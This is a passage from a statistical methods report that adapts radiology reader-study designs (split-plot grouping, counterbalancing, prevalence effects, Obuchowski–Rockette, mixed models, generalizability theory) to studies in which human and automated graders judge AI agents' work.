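With a gap of 0.05, two groups save 2,720 readings but need 64 more cases with a verified diagnosis. Obuchowski recommends the design mainly when the disease is not rare and patients have the confirming test anyway. The trade-off is even better in agent grading. If a reading takes an hour and the evaluator can establish the truth as fast as Sun and colleagues' panel, the 64 extra episodes take about 50 hours to verify and save 2,720 hours of grading (own arithmetic). But few agent studies will have 20 graders, and the savings shrink with fewer. With ten readers and the same gap, two groups need 2,960 readings instead of 4,000.

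*Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) compares several designs in a way that separates the effect of grouping from the effect of adding cases. I have converted its efficiency figures to variances, relative to a design with two groups of three readers.

| Design | Readers | Cases | Readings | Readings per reader | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
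| Two groups | 6 | 120 | 720 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Three groups | 9 | 120 | 720 | 80 | 0.83 |
| Four groups | 12 | 120 | 720 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Crossed, fewer cases | 6 | 60 | 720 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Crossed, same cases | 6 | 120 | 1,440 | 240 | 0.86 |
| Different readers per test | 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 120 | 1.11 |

Having every reader read every case, instead of splitting readers and cases into two groups, doubles the readings but lowers the variance by only 14%. With 720 readings, six readers give a more precise result on 120 cases split into two groups than on 60 cases that they all read. These figures depend on the simulation's settings, which gave cases a fairly strong influence on the difference between tests. They would favour two groups less with the nearly equal covariances that radiologists often find.

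Obuchowski and colleagues also used simulations to compare three ways of analysing grouped studies: a modified Obuchowski–Rockette test, a new analysis of variance and Gallas's U-statistics. All three had error rates slightly below 5% and nearly identical power. On data from a real trial of computer-aided diagnosis of breast cancer, all three gave a gain of 0.0076 in AUC, with p-values from 0.064 to 0.079.

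That trial is also a good guide for use A because it compared reading with and without a computer aid. The errors of the same reader's two AUCs had a correlation of 0.95, well above the values planners usually assume, presumably because the aid left most ratings unchanged. If an AI assistant for graders changes as few ratings, a study will need fewer episodes than the earlier plan, which assumed a correlation of 0.40. But the other two correlations differed by only 0.006, so grouping would save little.

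Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, proved that, for the empirical AUC and the same numbers of readers and readings, dividing readers and cases into groups gives a more precise comparison than having every reader read every case. The grouped design needs more cases with a verified diagnosis. They also validated the iMRMC software for both kinds of design. The MRMCaov package can analyse nested and partially paired designs, according to its documentation, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Variance*.

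The largest practical example is VIPER, a US Food and Drug Administration project that compared digital with film mammograms. Gallas describes five sub-studies with different mixes of cases, drawn from images of 716 women with dense breasts. Each sub-study had 20 radiologists in four groups of five. Recruiting was difficult, so radiologists could join several sub-studies if they read different cases in each, and 42 people filled the 100 places. VIPER found no difference in AUC between digital and film.

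In the sub-study with the lowest share of cancers, each radiologist read 174 cases with each method. Gallas compares the sub-study's standard errors with those of a crossed version.

| | Grouped design | Crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers: per reader / in total | 20 / 80 | 30 / 30 |
| Healthy cases: per reader / in total | 154 / 308 | 308 / 308 |
| Standard error of sensitivity | 0.038 | 0.056 |
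| Standard error of specificity | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Standard error of AUC | 0.023 | 0.041 |

The AUC is much more precise in the grouped design mostly because that design has 50 more cancers. Specificity is the fairer test of grouping, since both designs use the same 308 healthy cases. For specificity, the grouped design had half the readings and almost the same standard error. Overall, it used 3,480 readings per method. Gallas gives 8,700 for the crossed design, although 20 readers and 338 cases would make 6,760 (own arithmetic), so the grouped design needed about half to three fifths fewer readings.

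Mall evaluated the approach for a breast-imaging trial in *Implementation and value of using a split-plot reader design* and concluded that it could greatly reduce the cost of medium and large trials without harming their precision. Mall also found that a study can reach a target variance by using more cases and fewer readers, or the reverse. This would help an evaluator who has thousands of agent runs but only a few qualified experts, although more runs stop helping once var(T*R) dominates.

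### How agent studies assign graders

Agent studies rarely use a fully crossed design or planned groups. Feng and colleagues collected fewer than two comparisons per question, and Li and colleagues had two of their four raters score each consultation. Many teams collect several judgments on a few items to measure agreement and one judgment on each of the rest.

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, followed the last pattern. They collected 225 runs by agents that handled customer service or analysed data, and had AI judges flag the steps that seemed wrong and explain why. Three data scientists with over ten years' experience then marked each flag as correct, correct about the place but poorly reasoned, or unjustified. After training, all three annotated the same 15 runs, and the team randomly assigned each of the remaining 210 to one of them. Annotating a run took about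 20 minutes in customer service and 30 in data analysis, so the annotation took roughly 95 hours in total, compared with about 245 if everyone had annotated everything (own arithmetic). Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.78 on the 15 shared runs.

This is a sensible use of expert time for a dataset meant to help others improve AI judges, but it would be a weak basis for ranking the judges. Annotators found 58% of the flags from GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort fully correct, compared with 35% for the same model with low effort and 60% for Qwen3 (own arithmetic). The gap between 35% and 58% is large, but a fourth annotator could easily reverse the order of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B with high effort.

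Runs were assigned to annotators at random, so if one annotator rejects far more flags than the others, the likely cause is strictness rather than a bad batch of runs. Strictness cancels out of the comparison between judges, as it does in the design with different cases per reader, but only if the same person marked all three judges' flags on a run.

When only one annotator grades a run, an unusual run can't be distinguished from an unusual opinion about it. Cov2 and Cov3 between annotators can therefore be estimated only from the 15 shared runs. Those runs give a rough estimate of the noise that annotators share, with 14 degrees of freedom and a 95% interval from about half the estimate to two and a half times it. The estimate of how much annotators differ in which judges they favour comes from only three people, so it has two degrees of freedom and an interval from 0.3 to 40 times the estimate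 (own arithmetic, assuming normal distributions). Only adding annotators would narrow that interval much.

### How much overlap is enough

If each grader judges every assigned episode under both conditions, each provides a complete comparison, so graders don't need to share episodes to separate grader effects from condition effects. When no two graders share episodes, their gains are independent, and a paired t-test on them is valid. Some overlap still helps in planning the next study, because it shows how much of the noise graders share and therefore how much precision would be lost by having groups of graders judge the same episodes. Gallas offers two rules of thumb: at least three readers for each case, and at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases for each reader. By these rules, six graders can form two groups but not three. In use A, each grader would judge at least 40 episodes under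 both conditions, which takes 80 hours at an hour per grading (own arithmetic).

When different graders judge different conditions, overlap has to do the work of the missing comparison. Suppose one grader judged the old agent and another the new one, and both also judged some shared episodes. If the remainder variance is 1, as in the example, their ratings of a shared episode differ by their gap in strictness plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The shared episodes then pin down the gap this well (own arithmetic):

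| Shared episodes | 95% interval for the gap in strictness |
|---|---|
| 15 | ±0.8 points |
| 50 | ±0.4 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points |

Any error in the gap becomes an error in the comparison between the agents. A batch of 15 shared episodes, as in *Counsel*, would therefore be far too small to support a claim that one agent is half a point better than another.

The shared episodes also have to come from both agents. The stricter interview reviewer was much harsher on slow replies but barely harsher on the structure of the conversation. A correction estimated only from a slow agent's episodes would be too large for a fast agent with badly organised conversations. Sharing enough episodes from both agents to measure this already amounts to a small crossed study, and it would usually be simpler to have every grader judge both agents from the start.

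When tasks come from different professions, as in *GDPval*, the groups may have to be completely separate, because an accountant cannot sensibly calibrate a nurse's grading. This is harmless as long as the experts in each occupation judge every agent. The new analysis that Obuchowski and colleagues tested fits this situation because it treats groups as fixed, so the conclusion covers the occupations in the study and not professions in general. It needs at least two experts per occupation because it measures the spread between graders within each group.

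An evaluator who plans shared episodes should spread them over the whole study. Pisupati and colleagues used theirs as a first batch, right after the annotators had trained together, and then relied on periodic reviews by a senior annotator. Agreement measured that early may be higher than it is 50 runs later, when each grader has developed habits that the others never see.

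## Running the grading: order, memory, case mix and reporting

Some biases affect every grader alike, such as doing better on a second look at the same work, and the variance formulas cannot detect them. Radiologists guard against them in how they run the reading sessions, but they developed their procedures for images that take seconds or minutes to read, and some work less well when each reading takes an hour.

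### Remembering a case

A reader who judges the same case twice may remember it and do better the second time, whichever condition comes second. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 radiology experiments and found 68 in which memory could have biased the results. In 46 of these, researchers left a gap between the two readings, and the median gap was 14 days.

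Radiologists' memory for images is fairly poor. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists each interpreted ten chest radiographs without being told that a memory test would follow. After a median of 35 hours, they saw new images of six of those patients, mixed with images of six patients they had never seen. They recognised half of the repeated patients but also claimed to remember 20% of the new ones. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (2013), readers told old images from new ones with 60.7% accuracy, and warning them about the test did not help. Haygood and colleagues cite a study in which readers had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days.

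Agent episodes are probably much easier to remember than radiographs. Fink and colleagues' radiologists spent about a minute and a half on each image in the first session (own arithmetic), while a grader may spend an hour on an episode. Chest radiographs also look alike, but an episode has a particular client, an odd request or a memorable mistake. *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (2011) reports that radiologists recognised images with striking abnormalities more accurately, and recommends leaving out images with obvious incidental findings. An evaluator who left out episodes with memorable details would have few left. Haygood and colleagues also cite research on ordinary pictures, in which memory dropped sharply over the first month, but people still remembered after a year what they had remembered after a month.

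*Bringing light to the reading room*, which tested whether neuroradiologists read scans as well in a bright room, used a longer gap of more than six months, but an agent could be obsolete by then. It is safer for no grader to see an episode twice, as in the designs that swap conditions between groups of graders. If a second reading is unavoidable, the evaluator can check for memory by mixing in new episodes and asking graders which ones look familiar. *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement* describes such a check, using 12 old and 12 new radiographs after two months.

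### Which condition comes first

Studies usually protect against any remaining memory by counterbalancing, in which half of the readers start with one condition and half with the other. Of the 68 experiments that Haygood and colleagues examined, 22 did this and 14 showed the conditions to every reader in the same order. One especially careful study, *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, randomly divided 18 observers into two groups of nine that used the conditions in opposite orders, left more than 30 days between sessions, and shuffled the patients separately for each observer.

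Counterbalancing works if a first reading helps the second equally in both orders, which is doubtful when one condition is an AI assistant that explains what is wrong with an episode. Suppose the assistant raises graders' AUC by 0.05. On the second reading, graders who first judged the episodes alone gain another 0.02 from having seen them before. Graders who first used the assistant gain 0.06, because its explanations are easy to remember. Those who start alone will then appear to do 0.07 better with the assistant, and those who start with it will appear to do 0.01 worse with it than alone. The average is 0.03, so the study would understate the benefit (own arithmetic). If every grader started alone, the study would overstate it at 0.07.

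The two orders also make graders look more different from one another than they are. With six graders, the gap between 0.07 and −0.01 would add about 0.001 to the estimate of var(T*R), more than the 0.00073 assumed in the earlier plan for testing an assistant (own arithmetic). The evaluator can avoid this by including the order in the analysis or by balancing it within each grader. VIPER, the study of digital and film mammograms that Gallas describes, balanced it by having each radiologist read one set of cases on digital images and another on film, then swap at least 27 days later. Balancing suits agent studies, which have few graders, but it doesn't remove the bias from remembering the assistant's explanations.

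The order of cases within a session also matters. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes evidence from fields similar to radiology that people get worse at detecting targets as a session goes on, which researchers first observed in radar operators over the course of half an hour. Graders reading hour-long episodes will tire within a single episode as well as over a day, and their standards may drift over weeks. Evaluators should therefore give each grader a separate random order and mix the conditions throughout, instead of grading one agent's work in June and the other's in July.

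### Showing the AI's help straight after the first verdict

Another way to test an aid is sequential reading. The reader judges the case alone, records a verdict, and then immediately sees the aid's output and may change the verdict. Memory is not a problem because the reader is supposed to remember the first reading. Haygood and colleagues found this design in 22 of 110 experiments. Dong and colleagues' experts also followed it, scoring teaching videos alone and then with the AI judge's scores in view.

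Sequential reading saves time on long episodes because graders read each one only once. In the plan with six graders and 88 episodes, the first readings would take 528 hours. If reading the assistant's comments and revising the verdict took ten minutes each time, the total would be 616 hours, compared with 1,056 for two full readings (own arithmetic).

But the sequential design measures only what the assistant adds after a full unaided reading, so it cannot show whether the assistant saves time or whether graders who have it from the start read less carefully. Some of the gain may also come from simply taking a second look. An evaluator could test for this by asking graders to reconsider some episodes without the assistant for the same length of time. If graders will use the assistant from the first minute in practice, the study has to compare separate readings with and without it.

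### Blinding and training

Radiologists in a reader study normally don't know the reference diagnosis, and in 37 of the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, they also didn't know the patient's clinical information. Nobody can hide the reading condition from them, since they can see what kind of image is on the screen. Graders in use A also know whether they have an assistant.

In use B, graders who know which agent did the work may judge the agent's reputation instead of the work. Removing names is not enough, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that some models could be identified from their writing. Rewriting the episodes in a uniform style would hide more, but it would also change what the graders are judging. A simpler step is to check the blinding by asking graders at the end of the study to guess which agent produced each piece. With two agents and 20 guesses, a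 grader who could not tell them apart would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time (own arithmetic). A high score doesn't prove that blinding failed, because a grader who expects the new agent to be better will attribute the better work to it, and will often be right if it is better.

Training is one of the least reported safeguards, though it is one of the easier ones to add. Only six of the 51 studies stated that readers had practised with the rating scale. Gallas recommends written instructions that give readers a rubric and assure them that the study is not evaluating them. The observers in the bone-metastasis study practised on ten patients beforehand. People who grade AI agents also need practice episodes, which should come from outside the study.

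### When half the episodes are flawed

Researchers usually give a study a larger share of diseased cases than occurs naturally, since a sample with the natural share would contain too few. The larger share changes how people judge. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the "low-prevalence effect", in which people miss a target more often when it is rare and usually raise fewer false alarms. Most of the effect comes from people requiring stronger evidence before they report a target.

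In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 screening radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

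| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. A change of threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the radiologists also seem to have told the cases apart better in the laboratory. Under the usual model with normal distributions, the error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.83 in the clinic and about 0.90 in the laboratory (own arithmetic). With only 50 cancers, some of this difference could be chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the prevalence, but they argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

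VIPER is a cleaner test because all its readings took place in a study. Gallas reports that the ROC curves were nearly identical whether 11%, 29% or 50% of the cases were cancers, but the average reader called back more patients, both with and without cancer, as cancers became more common. AUC therefore seems to change less with enrichment than sensitivity and specificity do.

If agent graders behave like the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study, a sensitivity measured with half of the episodes flawed will be too high for ordinary use. Among 1,000 ordinary episodes, 50 of them flawed, graders would catch 35 instead of the 44 expected from that sensitivity (own arithmetic). Measuring sensitivity at the ordinary rate of flawed episodes would take too much grading. At 5% flawed, the 44 flawed episodes in the earlier plan would require 880 episodes and over 10,000 hours of grading. With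 weak agents, graders may instead overlook good work because it is rare. In Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark, only about 3% of attempts were acceptable.

Graders' expectations about the share of abnormal cases matter, as well as the true share. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reuses data from two experiments in which radiologists read 30 chest radiographs, 15 of them abnormal. Experimenters told them that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told 9, and 17 to 18 seconds when told 22. A false hint could therefore change how long graders spend on an hour-long task. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices adjusted their thresholds to the true share of abnormal cells only when they got feedback, so graders who are told nothing and get no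 feedback will probably keep whatever threshold they bring. It is best to tell graders the true share, as the breast ultrasound researchers did, and to rely on AUC.

An organisation that already employs experts to review agents' work can copy Evans and colleagues' clinic experiment by putting episodes with known flaws into the ordinary queue. There are no patient records to disguise, and the graders work under normal conditions. Since each episode goes to one grader, this measures the team's miss rate but not differences between graders. One possible remedy for missed flaws is a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that this seemed to help people searching baggage X-rays for rare targets, but nobody had tried it in radiology.

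Even a well-run laboratory study may not predict results in practice. For women with dense breasts, the clinical trial that supplied VIPER's images found an AUC of 0.78 for digital mammograms and 0.68 for film, but VIPER found no difference between the two. The trial had one reader for each image and VIPER had many, so the discrepancy doesn't show which result is closer to the truth.

### An AI assistant for reading breast ultrasound

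Two 2026 studies show how these choices look in practice. In both, the readers judged patients' cases, not agent episodes.

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists read 258 cases, half of them malignant. They decided whether to recall the patient, marked the lesion, and rated it from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant). After two weeks they read the same cases in a new random order with a commercial AI system's marks and scores on the screen. The researchers had calculated that 239 cases would give 85% power to detect a gain of 0.03 in AUC. The Obuchowski–Rockette analysis estimated a gain of 0.032, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.050.

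| Reader | Experience | AUC alone | AUC with AI | Change in specificity (points) | Median seconds, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialist, 17 years | 0.944 | 0.952 | −11.6 | 9.0 → 3.0 |
| 2 | General, 1 year | 0.913 | 0.937 | +21.0 | 3.0 → 2.4 |
| 3 | Specialist, 14 years | 0.931 | 0.974 | +7.8 | 5.7 → 5.2 |
| 4 | General, 38 years | 0.942 | 0.970 | −3.1 | 3.6 → 2.7 |
| 5 | General, 1 year | 0.890 | 0.941 | +20.1 | 2.6 → 2.0 |
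| 6 | General, 1 year | 0.903 | 0.937 | +11.6 | 2.1 → 2.2 |

Every radiologist's AUC rose, but the AI changed their thresholds in different directions. The time saving is less convincing. The published medians for all readers together are 6.0 seconds without AI and 3.0 with it, but the individual results imply that more than half of the unaided readings took 5.3 seconds or less (own arithmetic), and only Reader 1 became much faster. The subgroup analysis also probably contains a mistake. It gives an unaided AUC of 0.904 for the two specialists and 0.922 for the general radiologists, but the individual values in the table average about 0.94 and 0.91.

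Every reader worked unaided before using the AI. The researchers defend this order because it keeps the unaided readings free of the AI's influence, but they concede that readers may have remembered some lesions and that a counterbalanced design would have protected better against this. If a second reading alone added 0.01 to AUC, the gain from the AI would be about 0.02 and its interval would start at 0.003 (own arithmetic). Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software, which is a further reason to prefer a counterbalanced design.

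The most useful result for anyone testing a grading assistant is that the radiologists did worse with AI on the 33 cases that it got wrong. They made the right decision in 90 of 198 readings of those cases (45%) without AI, and in 71 (36%) with it (own arithmetic). An average gain can hide this kind of harm, so studies of grading assistants should report results separately for the episodes that the assistant misjudged.

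### Working with an agent on genomic cases

In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) never showed a reader the same case twice. They tested ClinGeX, an agent that helps specialists interpret genetic findings, with 45 professionals and 135 cases, assigning 15 readers and 45 cases to each of three kinds of task. Each reader judged nine cases: three without AI, three with the general chatbot DeepSeek and three with ClinGeX. Three different people read each case, one under each condition. An expert panel decided whether each conclusion was substantially correct.

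| Task | Without AI | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a genetic variant | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Interpreting findings in rare disease | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| Choosing the next step for a tumour | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

After statistical adjustment, ClinGeX's advantage over no AI was about 30 percentage points in the first two tasks and 33 in the third, all significant. The abstract compares ClinGeX only with the DeepSeek condition, which did worse than no AI in two of the three tasks.

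This design would suit agent episodes well, since many experts would accept nine gradings of an hour each. But no two readers judged the same case under the same condition, so the data can't be used to measure how much readers disagree. Three answers per condition are also far too few to measure one reader's gain. Zheng and colleagues analysed the results with a logistic model that lets readers differ in skill and cases in difficulty, but assumes that the assistance helps every reader equally on the log-odds scale. If it doesn't, the intervals may be too narrow. The 45 rare-disease cases also came from only 25 patients, which is another reason for caution.

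Median reading time fell from 60 minutes to 15 for the first task and from 30 to 15 for the second, according to estimates the readers gave after the study. Zheng and colleagues did not use the platform's timestamps because readers could stop mid-case for other work. Agent graders will take breaks too, so an evaluator who wants reliable times needs a pause button or an activity log.

Another part of the paper is closer to grading agents' work. Nine experts rated 669 reports that ClinGeX and two rival agents had written on 223 cases, without knowing which agent had written which. The same expert rated all three reports on a case, so differences in strictness between experts cancel out when the agents are compared. For the first of the three tasks, the experts gave the top rating for overall acceptability to 88.6% of ClinGeX's reports and about a third of each rival's. But only three experts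 covered each task and no two rated the same case, so the ratings are weak evidence of which agent other experts would prefer.

### What published reports leave out

Researchers must describe all these safeguards for anyone to judge them, and many don't. Haygood and colleagues found that the write-ups of 36 of the 68 experiments they reviewed omitted at least one of three basic details: the order of conditions, the order of images or the gap between readings. Dendumrongsup and colleagues counted omissions in the 51 studies they reviewed, and the last column of the table below adapts their list to agents.

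| Item | Missing or unclear in the 51 studies | What an agent-grading study should state |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experience: 11 | Profession, experience, recruitment and shared training |
| Blinding | Whether readers knew clinical information: 11 | What graders knew about the agent and the test results |
| Case mix | Whether readers knew the share of diseased cases: 28 | The true share of flawed episodes and what graders were told |
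| Order of cases | 14 | How the order was drawn for each grader |
| Order of conditions | 14 | Who started with which condition |
| Gap between readings | 8 | Its length, or that nobody judged an episode twice |
| Practice with the scale | No practice mentioned: 45 | The instructions and number of practice episodes |
| Distribution of ratings | 48 | Every rating, in a public file |
| Results for each reader | 13 | Each grader's figure of merit under each condition |
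| Numbers of cases | Diseased patients: 5 | Tasks, runs per task, and sound and flawed episodes |

These studies date from 2010 to 2012, so reporting may have improved since. But Dendumrongsup and colleagues found the studies by looking for papers that cited statistical work on reader studies, and suspect that the quality of these studies is better than average.

In 16 studies, researchers wrongly presented a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods were equivalent. Five studies had apparent discrepancies between the abstract, the text and the curves.

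Agent studies need to report a few things that radiology studies don't. Researchers should give the agent's version and the dates of its runs, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. They should also say whether graders saw the whole record or only the finished product, which tools graders could use to check the work, and whether there was a time limit. A grader who can open a spreadsheet and recalculate it has a different task from one who can only read the agent's description of it, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

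## When another analysis fits better

If graders give each episode a rating or a pass/fail grade, an evaluator may not need radiology's methods. A mixed-effects model, a regression with both fixed and random effects, can analyse the ratings directly, with graders and tasks as crossed random factors. It also handles missing gradings and yes-or-no outcomes, and free software can fit it.

For mean ratings this objection is largely right. The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz analysis is then an ordinary crossed analysis of variance, and a mixed model with the same terms gives the same F when the data are complete and all the variance estimates are positive. In R's `lme4` package, the model is

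`rating ~ agent + (1|grader) + (1|task) + (1|grader:agent) + (1|task:agent) + (1|grader:task)`

The term `grader:agent` is the test-by-reader interaction, and `task:agent` is its counterpart for tasks.

Psychologists reached the same conclusion independently of radiology. In many psychology experiments, participants respond to a sample of words or pictures. Since the 1970s, critics have warned that an analysis that treats these stimuli as fixed supports conclusions only about those particular stimuli. Generalizing beyond them from such an analysis is known as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Psychologists now have their own power calculations for experiments in which participants and stimuli are both random, and these also show that adding participants cannot make up for having too few stimuli.

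### Four analyses of one small study

In the invented study of three graders, four tasks and two agents, the new agent's average gain was 1.5 points. The choice of analysis matters because it changes the estimated uncertainty of that gain, though not the gain itself (my arithmetic, with a normal approximation for the bootstrap).

| Analysis | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| Mixed model without the `grader:agent` and `task:agent` terms | 0.5 to 2.5 |
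| Bootstrap that redraws graders and tasks | 0.0 to 3.0 |
| Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz or Obuchowski–Rockette, with Hillis's degrees of freedom | −0.4 to 3.4 |
| Mixed model with all the terms, with Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom | −0.8 to 3.8 |

The last two rows differ only in their degrees of freedom, and four tasks are too few to show which interval is better.

The first row repeats the t-test on 12 gains, an easy mistake to make. *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography* used a mixed model with a random intercept for each reader and each image as its main analysis of whether radiologists answered correctly. The intercepts let some readers be better and some images harder, but the model assumes that every reader gains equally from the restored images. The secondary analysis in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* makes the same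 kind of assumption, although its main analysis was Obuchowski–Rockette. A mixed model can replace the radiology methods only if it includes the interactions.

Even a complete mixed model can estimate the interaction as zero when there are few graders. Standard software does not allow negative variance estimates, so if three or four graders happen to agree closely, it sets var(T*R) to zero, and the test then assumes that all graders gain equally. Hillis's F-test avoids this by always keeping MS(T*R) in the denominator.

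### When the outcome is an AUC

An AUC is calculated by comparing flawed episodes with sound ones, so a mixed model has no obvious outcome to analyse for each episode. In the next invented study, three graders rate eight episodes from 1 (surely sound) to 5 (surely flawed), first alone and then with an assistant. They reject any episode they rate 3 or higher.

| Grader | Condition | Four flawed episodes | Four sound episodes | Correct verdicts | AUC |
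|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.813 |
| 1 | Assisted | 5, 5, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.938 |
| 2 | Alone | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.813 |
| 2 | Assisted | 5, 4, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.906 |
| 3 | Alone | 5, 4, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.813 |
| 3 | Assisted | 5, 5, 4, 2 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.875 |

No verdict changes, so a mixed model of the verdicts estimates a gain of zero. The Obuchowski–Rockette analysis estimates a gain of 0.094 in AUC, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25 (own arithmetic). Eight episodes are far too few to establish the gain, and Hillis's formula gives an implausible 773 degrees of freedom at this size. But the AUC analysis measures the improvement in ranking, which a larger study could confirm.

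An evaluator could instead fit a mixed model to the ratings and test whether the assistant widens the gap between ratings of flawed and sound episodes. Here the average gap grows from 1.33 to 2.17 points (own arithmetic). But graders can widen the gap without judging any better. If a grader working alone gave 2s, 3s and 4s, and with the assistant gave the same episodes 1s, 3s and 5s respectively, the gap would double and the AUC would stay the same.

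Radiologists often use both approaches. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* analysed AUC with the Obuchowski–Rockette method, and accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with mixed models. This is a sensible split for use A. The radiology methods also have the advantage of software for planning AUC studies, whereas people planning a study with a complex mixed model usually have to simulate it themselves.

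### Pass-or-fail outcomes

Mixed models for yes-or-no data usually work with odds, and the resulting odds ratios are easy to misread. In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, which compared monitors, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.99 times as high with one type as with the reference type, but the model's estimated accuracy rose only from 94% to 98%. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 80% (own arithmetic). Evaluators should report the difference in percentage points alongside the odds ratio.

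Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies*, offer a Bayesian alternative for small reader studies. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a stated range of plausible values, and updates it with the data. Their simpler model needs only the number of cases each reader judged correctly. It combines differences between readers and other unexplained variation into one quantity, γ. For n cases, the variance of a reader's count is 1 + (n − 1)γ times what it would be if the verdicts were independent. With 50 cases and a γ of 0.05, that is about 3.5 times (own arithmetic).

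The second model uses each verdict and adds terms for individual cases and for particular readers on particular cases. Neither model has a separate term for some readers gaining more than others, so an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about other graders would need to add one. In simulations, the simpler model's estimates had smaller errors than those of a classical linear model, especially with few readers. The linear model is a weaker comparison than the Obuchowski–Rockette method, so the simulations don't show that the Bayesian model is better than the standard analysis. An informative prior can help when only four graders are available, but part of the answer then comes from the prior, so the evaluator should show how the result changes with a vaguer one.

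### Generalizability theory

Reader studies ask whether two conditions differ. An evaluator with a dozen agents may instead want to know how reliably a study ranks them, which is the purpose of generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, applies it to AI models that answer test items scored by raters. In this report's notation, its generalizability coefficient is

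G = var(T) / [var(T) + error], with error = var(T*R) / r + var(T*C) / c + var(T*R*C) / (r × c).

Here var(T) is the variance of the agents' true average quality. The error is exactly half the variance of the difference between two agents in a crossed reader study (own derivation), so both approaches give the same benefit from adding graders and tasks. Generalizability theory also compares that error with how far apart the agents are. G ranges from 0, when the differences between agents' scores are all noise, to 1, when they are all real.

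The table uses the variances from the earlier invented ratings of two agents (own arithmetic).

| Design | G if agents differ widely (var(T) = 1) | G if agents are similar (var(T) = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 graders, 20 tasks | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 8 graders, 20 tasks | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 graders, 40 tasks | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 8 graders, 40 tasks | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The same study can therefore rank a mixed field of agents reliably but separate the best few poorly, so a benchmark's published reliability can mislead anyone using it to choose between two leading agents. With only two agents, var(T) is also nearly impossible to estimate, so an ordinary interval for their difference is more useful.

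### Bayesian regression for automated graders

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a framework for studies that use both human graders and autograders, which are language models that score other systems' work. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses regression to estimate the quality of the AI systems and the habits of the graders together.

UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* briefly summarises a framework that treats a score from 1 to 10 as an ordered category. The model assumes that nine cutpoints divide an underlying continuous scale of quality into the ten scores, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10. The evaluator can add terms for the grader, the system, the item or the length of the answer. The summary also lists counts of mistakes among the outcomes the framework can handle.

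A regression can show how graders differ, which an agreement rate alone does not. In simulated data, Krippendorff's alpha for people and autograders was below zero, which suggests serious disagreement. The regression showed that people consistently gave higher scores, and alpha rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the model's predictions. Differences in average strictness cancel out when every grader judges both agents, so the low alpha would have been a poor reason to abandon the study.

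The worked examples all use simulated data, and the models need a change before they can support claims about other graders. One version draws each grader's strictness from one distribution for people or another for autograders, but assumes every grader sees the same gap between the two systems. Another version, which tests whether autograders favour their own model family, gives each pair of grader and system a separate coefficient. Neither treats a grader's preference for one system as a random draw from a population. Adding a random term for that preference would bring var(T*R) into the framework. The models also assume that all graders share the same cutpoints, which is doubtful if some graders avoid the ends of the scale.

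### Resampling graders and items

Bootstrapping suits figures of merit that have no convenient variance formula. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resample both items and raters, keeping each rater's judgments together. In one of their datasets, 123 raters judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. They simulated a comparison between a model that matched the raters and a copy with 30% of its responses randomly altered.

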